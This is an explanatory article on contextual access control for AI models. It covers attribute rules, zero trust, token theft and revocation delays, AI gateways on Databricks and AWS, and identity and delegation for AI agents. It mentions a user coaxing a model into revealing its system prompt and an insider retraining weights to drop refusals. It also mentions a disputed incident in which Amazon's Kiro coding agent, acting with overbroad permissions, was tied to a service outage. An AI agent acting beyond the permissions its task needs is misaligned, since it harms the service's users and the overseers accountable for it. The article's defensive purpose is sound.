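# Contextual access controls for AI models: how companies decide who may use a model, for what, when and from where

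## What is contextual access control for an AI model?

Contextual access control is a method of deciding who may use a computer system, or part of one, by checking the circumstances of each request as well as the user's identity. Companies can apply it to an AI model much as they would to a payroll file or a customer database. For example, an employee might ask the company's chatbot a question from a work laptop and get an answer. A week later, the system might refuse the same question from the same employee and laptop because the company's monitoring software now rates the employee as more likely to leak data. Microsoft publishes instructions for setting up such rules in Entra, its service for managing logins. Under these rules, staff at a moderate level of "insider risk" can use generative AI services only from a device that meets the company's security requirements, and staff at an elevated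 level cannot use them at all.

The name on the account, the question and the model are the same in both cases, but a context signal differs. A context signal is a fact about a request that the rules take as input. Other common context signals are device state, network, country and time of day.

Both requests passed authentication, the step that establishes who or what is making a request. The second was refused at authorization, the decision whether an authenticated requester may do what it asks. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for federal agencies, stresses this distinction. It also allows the requester to be a program acting on behalf of a person or an organization, which matters here because requests to a company's model often come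 from other software.

### From roles to attributes

The established way to authorize large numbers of people is role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator defines roles such as manager or analyst, attaches permissions to each, and gives every employee one or more roles, so a new analyst gets the necessary permissions when someone assigns the analyst role. Before RBAC, the owner of each protected object kept a list of the people allowed to use it, and permissions piled up when owners forgot to remove people. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) points out that RBAC is based on the assumption that staff come, go and change jobs quickly, while the permissions each job needs change slowly.

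That assumption fails when access depends on circumstances, because a plain role can't include conditions. Suppose a company wants its analysts to query a model only from a managed laptop, during office hours and from approved countries. It would need one role for an analyst who meets all three conditions, another for an analyst on a managed laptop after hours, and up to eight roles in total for a single job. With n yes-or-no attributes, the worst case is 2^n roles, so ten attributes could require 1,024. Security people call this role explosion. In practice, most of those combinations would carry the same permissions or none, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that large organizations can end up with thousands of roles.

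Roles are also slow to change because someone has to assign them, usually based on a person's position in the organization. During a long exchange with a model, a user's laptop can fall behind on security updates, or the user can cross a border, and no administrator will reassign roles every time that happens.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) puts the conditions for access in rules rather than in a list of roles. When a request arrives, the system checks attributes of the requester, the thing requested and the surroundings against a written policy. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a bank that admits tellers between 7:30 am and 5:00 pm, and supervisors or auditors during the same hours if management has authorized them. When an attribute changes, the next decision can change without anyone editing a rule. A role can still be one of the attributes, which is why Hu and colleagues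 treat role-based access control (RBAC) as roughly a special case of ABAC.

The drawback of ABAC is that permissions become hard to read. Under RBAC, an auditor can look up what an analyst may do, but under ABAC the auditor may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order in which the system applies them. Kuhn and colleagues say this can make it impossible to work out how much risk a given job exposes the organization to. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to know which of its staff could, under some conditions, download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

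Kuhn and colleagues therefore recommend using roles for facts that change slowly and rules for facts that change fast. If four of the ten attributes are slow and six are fast, the company needs at most 2^4 = 16 roles and 2^6 = 64 rules. In the design they develop furthest, a user gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the applicable rules. Context can therefore only remove permissions, and the auditor can read the maximum from the role. Amazon Web Services (AWS) follows a similar pattern for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM* describes policies that an administrator attaches to a user, a group or a role. The administrator can add conditions to these policies, such as requiring a tag on the requester to match a tag on the resource.

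*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) reports that RBAC got 14.5% of decisions right and ABAC 58.5%, on synthetic requests to a system in which students submit, review and grade homework. The gap is plausible because many of the rules depended on changing facts, such as how many reviews a piece of homework already had. But the researchers computed the correct answers from the written policies, so attribute rules with all the same facts would have scored 100%. RBAC's score is also far below the roughly 50% that random guessing gets on yes-or-no questions. The percentages mostly reflect how the researchers set up the two older methods, and are poor evidence of what either can do in a company.

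### Zero trust

For a long time, the context signal companies relied on most was whether a request came from the internal network. An authenticated user inside the firewall could reach many systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), another NIST guide, explains that an attacker who gets past the perimeter can then move between systems unhindered. Zero trust is the principle that a requester should not be trusted just for being on the internal network. The name comes from John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester.

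Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain trusted areas. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and after that everyone near the boarding gates counts as trusted. They advise making the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource that needs protection. For a company with its own model, this means that a program on an internal server has to authenticate and obtain authorization just as a laptop in a café would, and that permission to use the model doesn't give access to anything else, such as the store that holds the model's weights.

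Rose and colleagues expect a system to reconsider access during a session, for instance after a set time, when the requester asks for a new resource, or when its behavior looks unusual. How often it does so depends on policy and cost. They define zero trust in terms of decisions on each *request*, but one of their basic tenets is that access is granted per *session*, and they accept that trust may have been evaluated "sometime recently". The difference matters little for opening a spreadsheet, but a session with a model can run to hundreds of prompts, and a check at the start can't take the later ones into account.

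The guide's tenets cover work inside an organization or with partner organizations. They exclude anonymous and consumer-facing services because an organization cannot impose its internal policies on the general public, though it may be able to apply some of them to registered customers. A company that sells access to an AI model can require its own engineers to use managed laptops, but it usually cannot require that of subscribers, so it has to rely on other evidence about who they are.

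### The rule as a function

Whatever the product, the general rule fits on one line:

permit the request if and only if P(subject, resource, action, environment) = true

Here P is the policy, and its four arguments correspond to the questions of who, what, when and where. The subject is the person or program asking. "What" covers both the resource (the thing the subject wants to use) and the action (what the subject wants to do with it), because reading a model's settings and changing them are different requests about the same object. The environment is everything relevant about the surroundings, including when and where the request is made.

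For example, a policy in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* lets one named role (subject) invoke (action) one model, Anthropic's Claude Instant (resource), through a particular private network connection (environment). AWS would refuse a request from the same role for a different model over that connection.

Contextual access control usually has two components. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns a decision to permit or deny the request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the request, carries out that decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard format for the messages between them, so that a company can buy the two components from different suppliers. The enforcement point sends a description of the subject, the action, the resource and, optionally, the context,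 and the decision point returns "true" (permit) or "false" (deny). The enforcement point must block the request if the result is "false", which is also the default if the evaluation fails with an error. A refusal can include a hint, such as an instruction to log in again with a stronger method.

Context is the only one of the four arguments that the standard makes optional, so a company can fully comply and still run a system that ignores time and place. The standard also doesn't settle where every fact belongs. Gazitt and colleagues list an IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) among the possible properties of a subject, but list the location of a request under context. The function gives the same answer either way, as long as the rules are written to check the place where the enforcement point put the fact.

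### What there is to protect

People speak of "access to the model" as if it were one thing. In practice a company has several assets to guard, and they call for separate rules:

- the weights, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run without the owner's controls;
- the endpoint, the network address at which the running model accepts requests;
- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the company places ahead of each user's text, and other configuration such as filter settings;
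- the logs of prompts and answers;
- the data the company trained the model on, and the documents the model can retrieve while it composes an answer.

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* reflects this division, listing one permission for invoking a model and others for reading stored prompts, changing the logging settings, customizing a model and retrieving material from a document collection. AWS also notes that customers typically encrypt a customized model and its training data with different keys, so that they can grant permission for each separately.

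The items in the list involve two kinds of harm, misuse and leakage. Misuse occurs when an outsider or an authorized user uses a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Leakage occurs when weights, configuration or confidential data reach someone not entitled to them.

| Asset | Misuse | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An engineer with legitimate access retrains a copy to drop its refusals | A thief copies the files and runs the model elsewhere |
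| Endpoint | A permitted user asks for help with a crime | Answers disclose secrets, or a rival collects enough of them to imitate the model |
| System prompt and configuration | An insider rewrites the instructions so that the model does forbidden work | A user coaxes the model into repeating its instructions |
| Logs | Someone switches logging off to hide forbidden use | Text that users pasted in reaches people with no right to it |
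| Training data | Someone plants examples that make the model behave as they want | The model reproduces private records from its training |
| Retrievable data | An employee has the model compile a file on a former partner | An answer quotes a document that the requester could not open |

*Access Controls*, part of a security guide from the US research organization RAND, links access control to much the same dangers, including model theft, poisoned training data and the disclosure of sensitive information. A company can undo much more of the damage from some of these dangers than from others. It can close an account at the endpoint as soon as it notices misuse, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

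### Why a model is harder to govern than a file

Someone who grants permission to read a file can open it and see what the reader will see, but someone who grants permission to query a model can't see in advance what the user will get from it. AWS describes its "InvokeModel" action as running a model on whatever input the request contains, and classes it as "Read" access, the same class as looking up the model's description. That one permission covers translating a menu, drafting a layoff letter and asking for help to break into a neighbor's network.

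The policy function has no separate argument for purpose, and the conditions add little information about it. The Bedrock-specific conditions that an administrator can attach to the action cover such things as which content filter applies, how the service routes the call and which service tier handles it. AWS has an operation for submitting a use case for access to a model, but the use case is not among the conditions on each call. A company can partly restrict use by purpose with tags, labeling one deployment "customer support" and letting only the support team call it. But the label describes the deployment, and a member of the team can still type anything into it. Requiring a content filter goes further, but the access rule only ensures that the filter is present, and the filter checks the text. Rose and colleagues note more generally that a checkpoint cannot apply policies beyond its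 own position in the flow of traffic.

When a model can fetch documents, it is harder to say whether the subject is the model or the person asking. If the model has broad permissions of its own, an employee with narrow ones can ask it for documents they aren't allowed to open. Programmers have long called this the confused deputy problem, which AWS describes as one party without a permission coercing a more privileged party into acting for it. One remedy is to let the model retrieve only what the person asking is entitled to see. Whether the model can be trusted to apply that rule itself is a separate question.

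Even that remedy doesn't stop a model from combining documents to work out a fact that none of them states. Suppose an employee may open a budget that gives a department's total pay, and also a set of hiring forms that give the pay of everyone in it except the director. If the employee asks what the director earns, a model with both documents can find the answer by subtraction. Gazitt and colleagues let an enforcement point send requests about many documents in a single message, but the decision point evaluates each request independently. It can therefore return "true" for both the budget and the forms without any rule having considered the two together. A patient employee could always have done the same sum by hand, but a model can do it in seconds and can search thousands of documents for the missing figure.

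## How is a request judged by who, what, when and where?

Suppose an engineer uses a laptop at ten in the morning to ask the company's model a question. Several systems handle the request before it reaches the model, and each relies on facts that another system collected.

### From login to log entry

After the engineer logs in, the login service issues an access token, a string of characters that the laptop attaches to every later request so that the engineer doesn't have to log in each time. In Microsoft Entra, a token normally lasts one hour, after which the laptop has to fetch a new one.

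The laptop then sends the question and the token to the model's endpoint. The policy enforcement point in front of the endpoint checks that the token is genuine and passes a description of the request to the policy decision point. According to Rose and colleagues, the decision point can also use records of users and their attributes, records of the company's devices and their condition, the minimum requirements for the resource, and reports of current attacks. The decision point evaluates the rules, logs the decision and signals the enforcement point to open or refuse the connection. If the connection opens, the model receives the question and its answer goes back to the laptop.

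A useful log entry includes the requester, the resource, the action, the time, the decision and the rule behind it. It also needs the context signals at the time of the request, such as the requester's job and the software on their laptop, because these may change before anyone investigates.

### Conflicts, missing facts and outages

Under default deny, the decision point refuses every request that no rule permits. Cedar, a language for writing access rules, works this way, and a Cedar rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. A security team can therefore write a prohibition that no permission added later by another team can undo. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies default deny and this order of precedence to AI agents that call tools.

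Other systems score each request and compare the total with a threshold. Rose and colleagues distinguish this approach from rules that require every condition to hold. Suppose a resource needs 70 points, and the company gives 40 for a managed laptop, 40 for a strong login, 20 for a familiar network and 20 for normal hours. Someone who sits down at an engineer's managed laptop, on the office network during normal hours, can reach 80 without the strong login. Scores adapt well to changing conditions, but they let several weak signals make up for a missing strong one.

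When a request lacks a fact that a rule checks, the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. In the rule language described in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, if a request carries no network information, the condition "the network is the office network" is false and "the network is not the office network" is true. A rule that forbids every network other than the office network therefore blocks the request, while a rule that forbids a list of known bad networks lets it through. AWS also offers "if exists" conditions, which check a fact only when it is present, so a check on the requester's address passes when the request has no address.

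In Cedar, a condition that reads a missing attribute produces an error, and the decision point skips the whole rule, so a prohibition with such an error doesn't apply to that request. Cedar's designers chose this because otherwise one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could lock everybody out. An application can read the error report that comes with the decision and refuse anyway, which seems wise for something like model weights. The standard by Gazitt and colleagues instead treats a failed evaluation as a refusal.

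Companies face a similar choice when the decision point goes down. If the enforcement point refuses every request until the decision point returns, nobody can use the model. Letting requests through would keep people working, but anyone able to knock out the decision point could then switch off the rules. Rose and colleagues recommend running copies of the decision point in several locations, partly because an attacker could cause an outage.

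### Who is asking

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three security levels for logins. At the lowest level, a password alone is enough, and the guidelines recommend a fresh login at least every 30 days. The middle level requires two factors, such as a password and a code from a phone, and the guidelines recommend a fresh login every 24 hours or after an hour of inactivity. The highest level requires a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its hardware and a fresh login at least every 12 hours.

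Keys at the highest level must also be phishing-resistant. A person can type a password or a code into a fake website, which can pass it to the real one. A phishing-resistant key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse.

Attackers respond by targeting people and session tokens. Microsoft (2026) describes callers who pose as the company's helpdesk, tell an employee to update a passkey (a phishing-resistant key stored on a phone or computer), and send a link to a copy of the Microsoft login page. The passkey update is often just a pretext. The fake page captures the employee's credentials and session token, or the employee unknowingly approves a login that the attacker started. A strong key is little help in the second case, because the employee uses it correctly to approve the attacker's login.

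A stolen token is useful to a thief because most services accept it from whoever presents it. Microsoft watched a group it calls Storm-2755 reuse stolen tokens to sign in about every 30 minutes, without passing the login checks again, until responders revoked the sessions. One countermeasure ties tokens to the device that obtained them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes Entra's version, which aims to stop an attacker from using a stolen long-lived token to get new access tokens.

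Identity is harder to establish for programs than for people. A program can't press a button on a security key, so it often authenticates with an API key, a long secret string that a developer stores in its settings. Anyone who finds the string can pose as the program. Requests from programs can also lack context. AWS can check whether a person used a second factor within the past hour, but requests made with long-term keys don't include that information. A company can limit what a stolen key can access. Google announced that from June 19, 2026, its Gemini API would reject keys that developers had not restricted to particular services.

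### What they are asking for

The model's name and the requested action are the most reliable facts in the decision because the request won't work without them. For example, a thief who labels a download as a query will get a response to the query instead of the download.

Which version of a model will answer a request is less certain. Databricks' *Discover and govern access to model services* describes named services that can route a question to a main model or a fallback. Permission to use a service covers whichever model answers, and the service's owner can change which models it uses. A company that has approved only one version for medical questions, for example, needs a rule that names that version.

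Access rules based on data labels work only if someone labels the data correctly. One of Cedar's example policies forbids people from viewing photos tagged "Private" unless they own them. The rule doesn't protect a private photo that its owner forgot to tag. Similarly, a rule based on folders doesn't protect a confidential contract that someone saved in the wrong folder.

Stated purpose is the least reliable input. The company can check a login against a key and a device against its records, but its only evidence of purpose is usually the requester's own statement, which can easily be false. Rose and colleagues say that a company should recognize its own devices by credentials it issued, and never by information it can't authenticate, such as a network identifier that an attacker can fake. A stated purpose doesn't meet that standard, and even an honest answer may stop being true during the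 conversation.

Companies commonly strengthen a stated purpose in one of two ways. They can require the number of an open work ticket, which shows that a task exists but not that the request serves it. Or they can use software to infer the purpose from the requester's activity, as MLflow's *What is AI model access control?* suggests for AI agents, but then the rule depends on a guess. A stated purpose is more useful after the request has been made. If an engineer wrote "fixing a billing bug" and then asked about nerve agents, an investigator reading the log would have a specific mismatch to ask about.

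### When they are asking

The server's clock supplies the time of a request, so the requester can't easily falsify it. But the time proves little, because engineers work late and travel, and a thief can wait until working hours.

The time of a request is more informative when combined with the person's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of an accountant who normally works office hours and suddenly logs in at midnight from an unrecognized place. They suggest an alert and a stricter identity check, which an honest accountant can pass. They also imagine a personnel officer who usually opens 20 to 30 records a day and one day requests more than 100. A system that judges each request separately would allow them all, since the officer may open any one of the records. Detecting the change requires keeping a history for every user, and staff will resent the system if it raises too many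 false alarms.

Time also limits how long a permission lasts. Standing access stays valid whether or not anyone is using it. Just-in-time access is permission for a stated task and a short period, after which it lapses. Suppose an engineer needs to handle a model's weights twice a week, for two hours each time:

2 grants × 2 hours = 4 hours a week

4 ÷ 168 = 0.024, or about 2.4% of the week

With standing access the figure would be 100%. The 2.4% is the chance that the permission will be active if a thief takes over the account at a random moment and has to act immediately. But a thief can often wait, and one who stays in the account for a week will be there for both grants. Two hours is enough time to steal the weights, since copying a terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes.

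A thief who can request a grant doesn't have to wait. If the system approves any request with a plausible reason, the protection depends on stated purpose, the weakest input. Just-in-time access protects much better if each grant requires something the thief probably lacks, such as a colleague's approval or a fresh login with a hardware key.

### Where they are asking from

"Where" covers the state of the device as well as its location. On a managed laptop, the company's software can report the operating system version, missing security updates and signs of tampering. Rose and colleagues note that without such software, a company can examine a device only when it connects, and may learn little about it. Even with this software, malware that fully controls a laptop may be able to make it look healthy.

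A request's network address is easy to read but often misleading. A company may send login traffic through one connection and other traffic through another, so the login service sees an office address while the application sees an unfamiliar one. If Microsoft's login service, Entra, sees an approved address and the application doesn't, Entra issues a one-hour token that suspends the application's address check. Administrators can choose a strict mode without this exception, but it may lock out legitimate staff on a complicated network. Some internet services also share addresses among customers, so a company that trusts such an address may also be trusting the service's other customers.

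Software estimates a user's country by looking up their IP address in a database. A virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere, can make a user in one country appear to be in another. NIST allows an unexpected location to trigger extra checks, but doesn't count location as a login factor. Entra can't apply country rules as promptly as rules about particular IP addresses, so a user who crosses a border may keep access until their token expires.

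Physical site is the hardest of these signals to fake from a distance. A company can put a terminal in a locked room, connect it to the protected system by a dedicated cable, and block all other connections to that system. The company must then control who enters the room, and this setup is too inconvenient for everyday chatbot questions.

### One policy and three requests

The following policy uses all four inputs. It covers one model and its weights.

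```
Start with DENY.
Treat any missing fact as "not proved".

Rule 1: PERMIT querying the model
        if the user is an engineer
        and logged in with a phishing-resistant key.

Rule 2: PERMIT downloading the weights
        if the user is an engineer
        and has an unexpired download grant approved by a colleague.

Rule 3: FORBID everything
        unless the device proves that the company manages it.

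Rule 4: FORBID everything from 22:00 to 06:00
        unless the user logged in within the past hour.

If any FORBID rule applies, DENY.
Otherwise, if any PERMIT rule applies, ALLOW.
Otherwise, DENY.
Log the request, the facts, the rules that applied and the decision.
```

At ten in the morning, the engineer queries the model from a managed laptop after logging in with a hardware key. Rule 1 permits the request and neither prohibition applies, so the engineer gets an answer.

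Five minutes later, the same engineer, on the same laptop and network, asks to download the weights. Rule 1 covers only queries, and Rule 2 requires a grant that the engineer doesn't have. No rule permits the download, so the system refuses it under default deny, even though no rule forbids it.

At three the next morning, a thief sends a query from a rented server using a token stolen from the engineer. The token still shows that the engineer logged in with a strong key, so the request passes Rule 1. Rule 3 stops it because the server can't prove that the company manages it. Rule 4 also stops it because the engineer last logged in the previous morning. Rule 4 has to use the time of that login rather than the age of the token, because a thief who keeps renewing a session, as Storm-2755 did, may always have a fresh token.

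A small change in wording would badly weaken the policy. If Rule 3 said "FORBID everything if the device is reported as unmanaged", and the system didn't treat missing facts as unproved, Rule 3 would not block a server that reported nothing. Rule 4 would still stop the thief at three in the morning, but not at ten in the morning. Under either version, a thief who controlled the engineer's own laptop during the day could send queries, because every fact would match the engineer's first request.

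### How long a revoked permission lasts

Once the company discovers the theft, it has to revoke the token, but a revoked token can keep working for some time. Leon (2026), of the security company Aikido, measured this delay for one kind of credential in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until Google's servers stopped accepting them. Over ten trials, the median delay was around 16 minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Faster requests might have revealed a longer delay.

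| Change | How long the old permission may last |
|---|---|
| Deleting a Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes (Leon) |
| Deleting a newer type of Gemini key | About 1 minute (Leon) |
| Deleting a Google service account key, used by programs | About 5 seconds (Leon) |
| Withdrawing permission to query a model service | A few minutes (Databricks) |
| Disabling an Entra account, where the application receives revocation notices | Up to 15 minutes (Microsoft) |
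| Disabling an Entra account, where it doesn't | Usually up to 1 hour, when the token expires (Microsoft) |
| Changing a user's group or an access policy in Entra | Up to a day (Microsoft) |

The old Google keys gave access to Gemini, so a thief could use those minutes to copy uploaded files and stored conversations. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened Leon's report on May 22, 2026, as a top-priority bug. Google's other credentials had much shorter delays, which suggests that the company's size didn't make the old keys' delay unavoidable.

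If these delays extend each two-hour grant by 23 minutes, total weekly exposure rises from 4 hours to about 4.8, or 2.8% of the week. The increase is proportionally larger for short tasks. A program that needs a key for five minutes may leave it usable for 28.

Microsoft found that shorter token lifetimes made its services less reliable and more annoying without removing the risk. Entra now notifies applications when an administrator disables an account or a user changes a password. Since these applications no longer depend on expiry alone, their tokens can last up to 28 hours, though Office 365 for IT Pros cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. Microsoft built the system first for its email, chat and file services, so a company that uses Entra to protect its own model has to check that the model's endpoint can act on the notices. Programs need the same treatment as people.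 *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) discusses an August 2026 post about instant revocation for programs' tokens.

### Rules too complex to check

A careful reader can work out what the example policy's four rules do. A large company may have hundreds of rules, written by different teams over several years, which makes them as hard to audit as Kuhn and colleagues warn. Cedar's fixed order of precedence makes auditing easier because a reader can understand each prohibition without studying the permissions. According to AWS's *Cedar overview*, the language also supports automated analysis. Such tools can show what a set of rules allows, but someone must still decide whether that is what the company wants.

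Some researchers have tried to recover simpler rules from past decisions, a method called policy mining. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested whether language models could do this. They generated random rules and used them to decide which users could open which objects. They then gave a model those decisions and the attributes of the users and objects, and the model had to write rules that reproduced the decisions.

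With 225 decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect, and some of its rule sets were shorter than the originals. ChatGPT did poorly in three of five cases, and the researchers dropped it. They also reran weak results and kept the better attempt, which inflates the scores. Deny rules caused problems even at this size. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could write both permit and deny rules, its policy reproduced none of the correct permissions in one of the five cases.

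The results became erratic as the number of decisions grew. At 4,000 decisions, only 17% of the permissions granted by one Gemini 2.5 Pro policy were correct (a precision of 0.17). By the reported scores, it would have allowed more than a thousand requests that the original rules refused. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason step by step, reached a precision of 0.99 on the same number of decisions, but it needed about 112 rules where the original policy had 20. At 5,000 decisions, its rules refused 85% of the requests they should have permitted. Overall accuracy was often respectable, but it is a weak measure here because only about 10% of the original decisions were permits, so a policy that refused every request would have scored about 90%.

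More and Sural used 2025 models, and current ones may do much better. A company can easily check the rules a new model proposes by running them over its old logs and counting the decisions that differ from the logged ones. Full agreement would still leave two problems. If the old system gave someone too much access, the new rules will preserve the mistake. And the log may contain few or no examples of the requests that matter most, such as a query from a rented server at three in the morning. More and Sural left time and place out of their experiment, so it doesn't show how well models handle those cases.

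## How do companies control which staff, programs and agents may call a model?

Companies often enforce policies like the one for the engineer's laptop through an AI gateway, a proxy between callers and models that checks permissions, stores the API keys for outside providers and keeps logs. If every team wrote the checks into its own applications instead, the company would soon have a different version of the policy for each team.

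### The path of a request

A person or program logs in with a company account and sends its request to a gateway instead of directly to the model. Databricks' *AI governance guide* describes this process in Unity Gateway, part of the Databricks data platform. The gateway authenticates the caller, checks a central catalog for permission to use the requested model, and forwards the request. The model may run on Databricks' servers or belong to an outside provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that runs a model on its own hardware can put a gateway in front of it in the same way.

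The gateway also limits spending and the number of requests, and it records who called which model and when. It can store the full text of prompts and answers, which helps investigators but creates a new collection of confidential data that needs its own access rules. Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* describes a beta feature that also checks the content of each request and answer and can, for example, block a prompt containing personal data.

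When the request goes to an outside provider, the gateway adds the provider's key. According to Databricks' *Discover and govern access to external model providers (model provider services)*, callers never see this key, and even an administrator who replaces it can't read the old one. So when an employee leaves, the company only has to disable that person's account.

These controls fail if a developer has their own provider key. The provider checks the key but not the company's policy, so the rules on devices, hours and approved models don't apply, and the request never appears in the gateway's logs. The bill also does little to show who made the request. Databricks, which sells a product in this area, points out that a company can see the total it owes a provider but not which team incurred the charges.

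A company has to block direct access to a model as well as provide an approved route. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a rule that stops everyone in an organization from creating or using API keys for Bedrock, which leaves them with the ordinary role-based login. A milder rule blocks only new keys that would last 30 days or more.

### One rule for a whole family of models

Databricks keeps the models it hosts in a shared folder, and by default every user in a customer's account can query all of them. An administrator can instead set separate permissions for each model, but must then set new ones whenever Databricks adds a model.

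Databricks' *ABAC GRANT policies* describes rules that grant access by tag. Databricks labels each hosted model with its family and the company that created it. One example policy lets data scientists, except contractors, query every model with the creator tag "anthropic". If Databricks adds another Anthropic model, those data scientists can query it without anyone editing the policy.

Removing a family takes more work. Databricks' *Tutorial* does it with a rule that amounts to this:

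```
For each model in the shared folder:
    PERMIT all users to query it
        if it has a family tag
        and that tag is not the excluded family.
```

The administrator writes the rule twice, because a policy covers only one type of object. One copy covers the models and the other covers model services, the named routes through which people can also reach them. The administrator then revokes the default permission on the folder. Until that happens, the new rule removes nothing, because Databricks adds together the permissions from every source:

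a user's permissions = direct grants ∪ policy grants

In Databricks, either a direct grant or a policy is enough to give a user access, whereas the design that Kuhn and colleagues develop furthest requires both the role and the rule. A contractor whom the Anthropic policy leaves out can therefore still query an Anthropic model if an old direct grant permits it. An auditor can easily miss this, because the command that lists direct grants doesn't show permissions that come from policies. Databricks advises customers not to use both methods for the same permission.

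Revoking the default also removes everyone's access to the built-in AI Functions, including one that runs Python code. The tag policies don't support these functions, so the administrator has to restore access to them one by one.

The first condition in the rule keeps out models without a family tag, which the second condition alone would presumably let through. The rule still lets everybody use any new model family as soon as it arrives, provided it has a tag. The tutorial is stricter about tool servers and permits only those that an administrator has tagged "approved".

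These policies set who may do what. Their conditions test the model's tags but not the time, the network or the state of the caller's laptop, so the company has to check those at login.

Amazon's cloud starts from a similar default. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers used to switch on each model by hand, but Bedrock now opens its serverless models (those that don't require the customer to manage servers) automatically. An administrator can block a family of models across an organization with a one-line prohibition, such as one covering every model whose name begins with "deepseek.", and no permission that a team adds later can override it. Databricks also has prohibitions, but its *ABAC DENY policies (Beta)* applies them to the privilege of managing access control, not to querying a model.

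For a company with a legal duty to exclude a model, AWS's approach is safer because nobody has to find and revoke every old grant. But the pattern matches names in Amazon's catalog, so the company would need a separate rule to block a copy of the same weights that a team had imported under another name. AWS also warns that a list of blocked models needs constant upkeep, and recommends instead blocking everything outside an approved list.

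### Whose permissions does a shared service use?

When someone queries a model service, Databricks checks that the caller may use the service, then that the service's owner may use the model behind it. The caller needs no permission for the model itself.

Suppose a team lead who may query Anthropic models creates a service that routes to one of them, then lets the whole department use it. A contractor in the department can now query the model through the service, even though the company's policy on Anthropic models doesn't include contractors. Every rule has worked as written, but the lead has in effect shared their permission, and someone who reads only the policy on the models won't see that.

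This design spares callers a growing list of permissions and lets the owner replace a model without asking an administrator to update everyone's access. If Databricks used the caller's permissions instead, the contractor's request would fail, but so would many legitimate requests each time the owner changed the route. Permission to create and share services therefore deserves about as much care as permission to use the models.

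It also makes the owner a single point of failure. If the owner loses access to a provider that the service depends on, requests fail for everyone, including people who still have permission to use the service. A dedicated account with only the permissions the service needs would make a better owner than an employee who might change jobs.

Requests can bypass filters in the same way. Suppose a company attaches a filter for personal data to its connection with a provider. The filter runs when someone queries the connection directly, but not when the request arrives through a model service, which applies only its own policies. The administrator has to attach the filter to both the connection and the model service.

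### Agents as callers

Many callers are now AI agents, programs that use a model to plan a task and carry it out by calling tools. A coding agent might query a model a hundred times in an afternoon and, between queries, read files, run tests and change a live system. The company has to decide which models the agent may call and what it may do for the person who started it.

The easiest option is to give an agent the same permissions as its user. In December 2025, the AWS service that customers use to view their spending failed in one region, in an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon employees told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that the company gave such tools the same permissions as their operator, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames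 a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

The two sides disagree about whether the engineer or the AI was to blame, but in both accounts the tool was using a role with too many permissions. A separate, narrower role for the tool might have limited the damage in either case. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

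A separate identity also lets investigators tell an agent's actions from its user's. If an engineer's agent deletes a file using the engineer's token, the log shows only that the engineer deleted it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative called an on-behalf-of token. The agent presents its own credential along with the user's token, and the login service issues a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. The service that receives the new token can then apply rules to either of them, such as "engineers may delete files, but their agents may not". The company can also shut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the engineer.

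Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible NIST project on telling agents apart from people, linking each agent to a user and logging what each agent does. They ask how a company can give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE is still inviting comments, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

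### Narrowing a permission to the task

Ideally, an agent can do only what the user may do, what the company allows that agent to do, and what the task requires:

agent's permissions = user's ∩ agent's ∩ task's

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarize last week's customer complaints and post the summary to a team channel. The engineer can read the whole customer database and change the company's website. The company allows the agent to read databases and post messages. The task requires one table and one channel, so the agent should get access only to those. If it hands part of the work to another agent, the second agent should get even less access.

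Most agents get permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. An OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a type of action. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A proposed extension can include the amount and the recipient, but then every call needs its own permission, and the user ends up confirming each step. *Beyond OAuth* instead proposes working out the permitted operations from the user's written request and checking each call against them.

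*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token can record a chain of delegation from a user to one agent and then to another without reducing permissions at any step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent designs, describes cryptographic methods that prevent a later delegation from expanding the original permission. But if a model chooses the original limits, it can choose them badly, and these methods won't correct the mistake.

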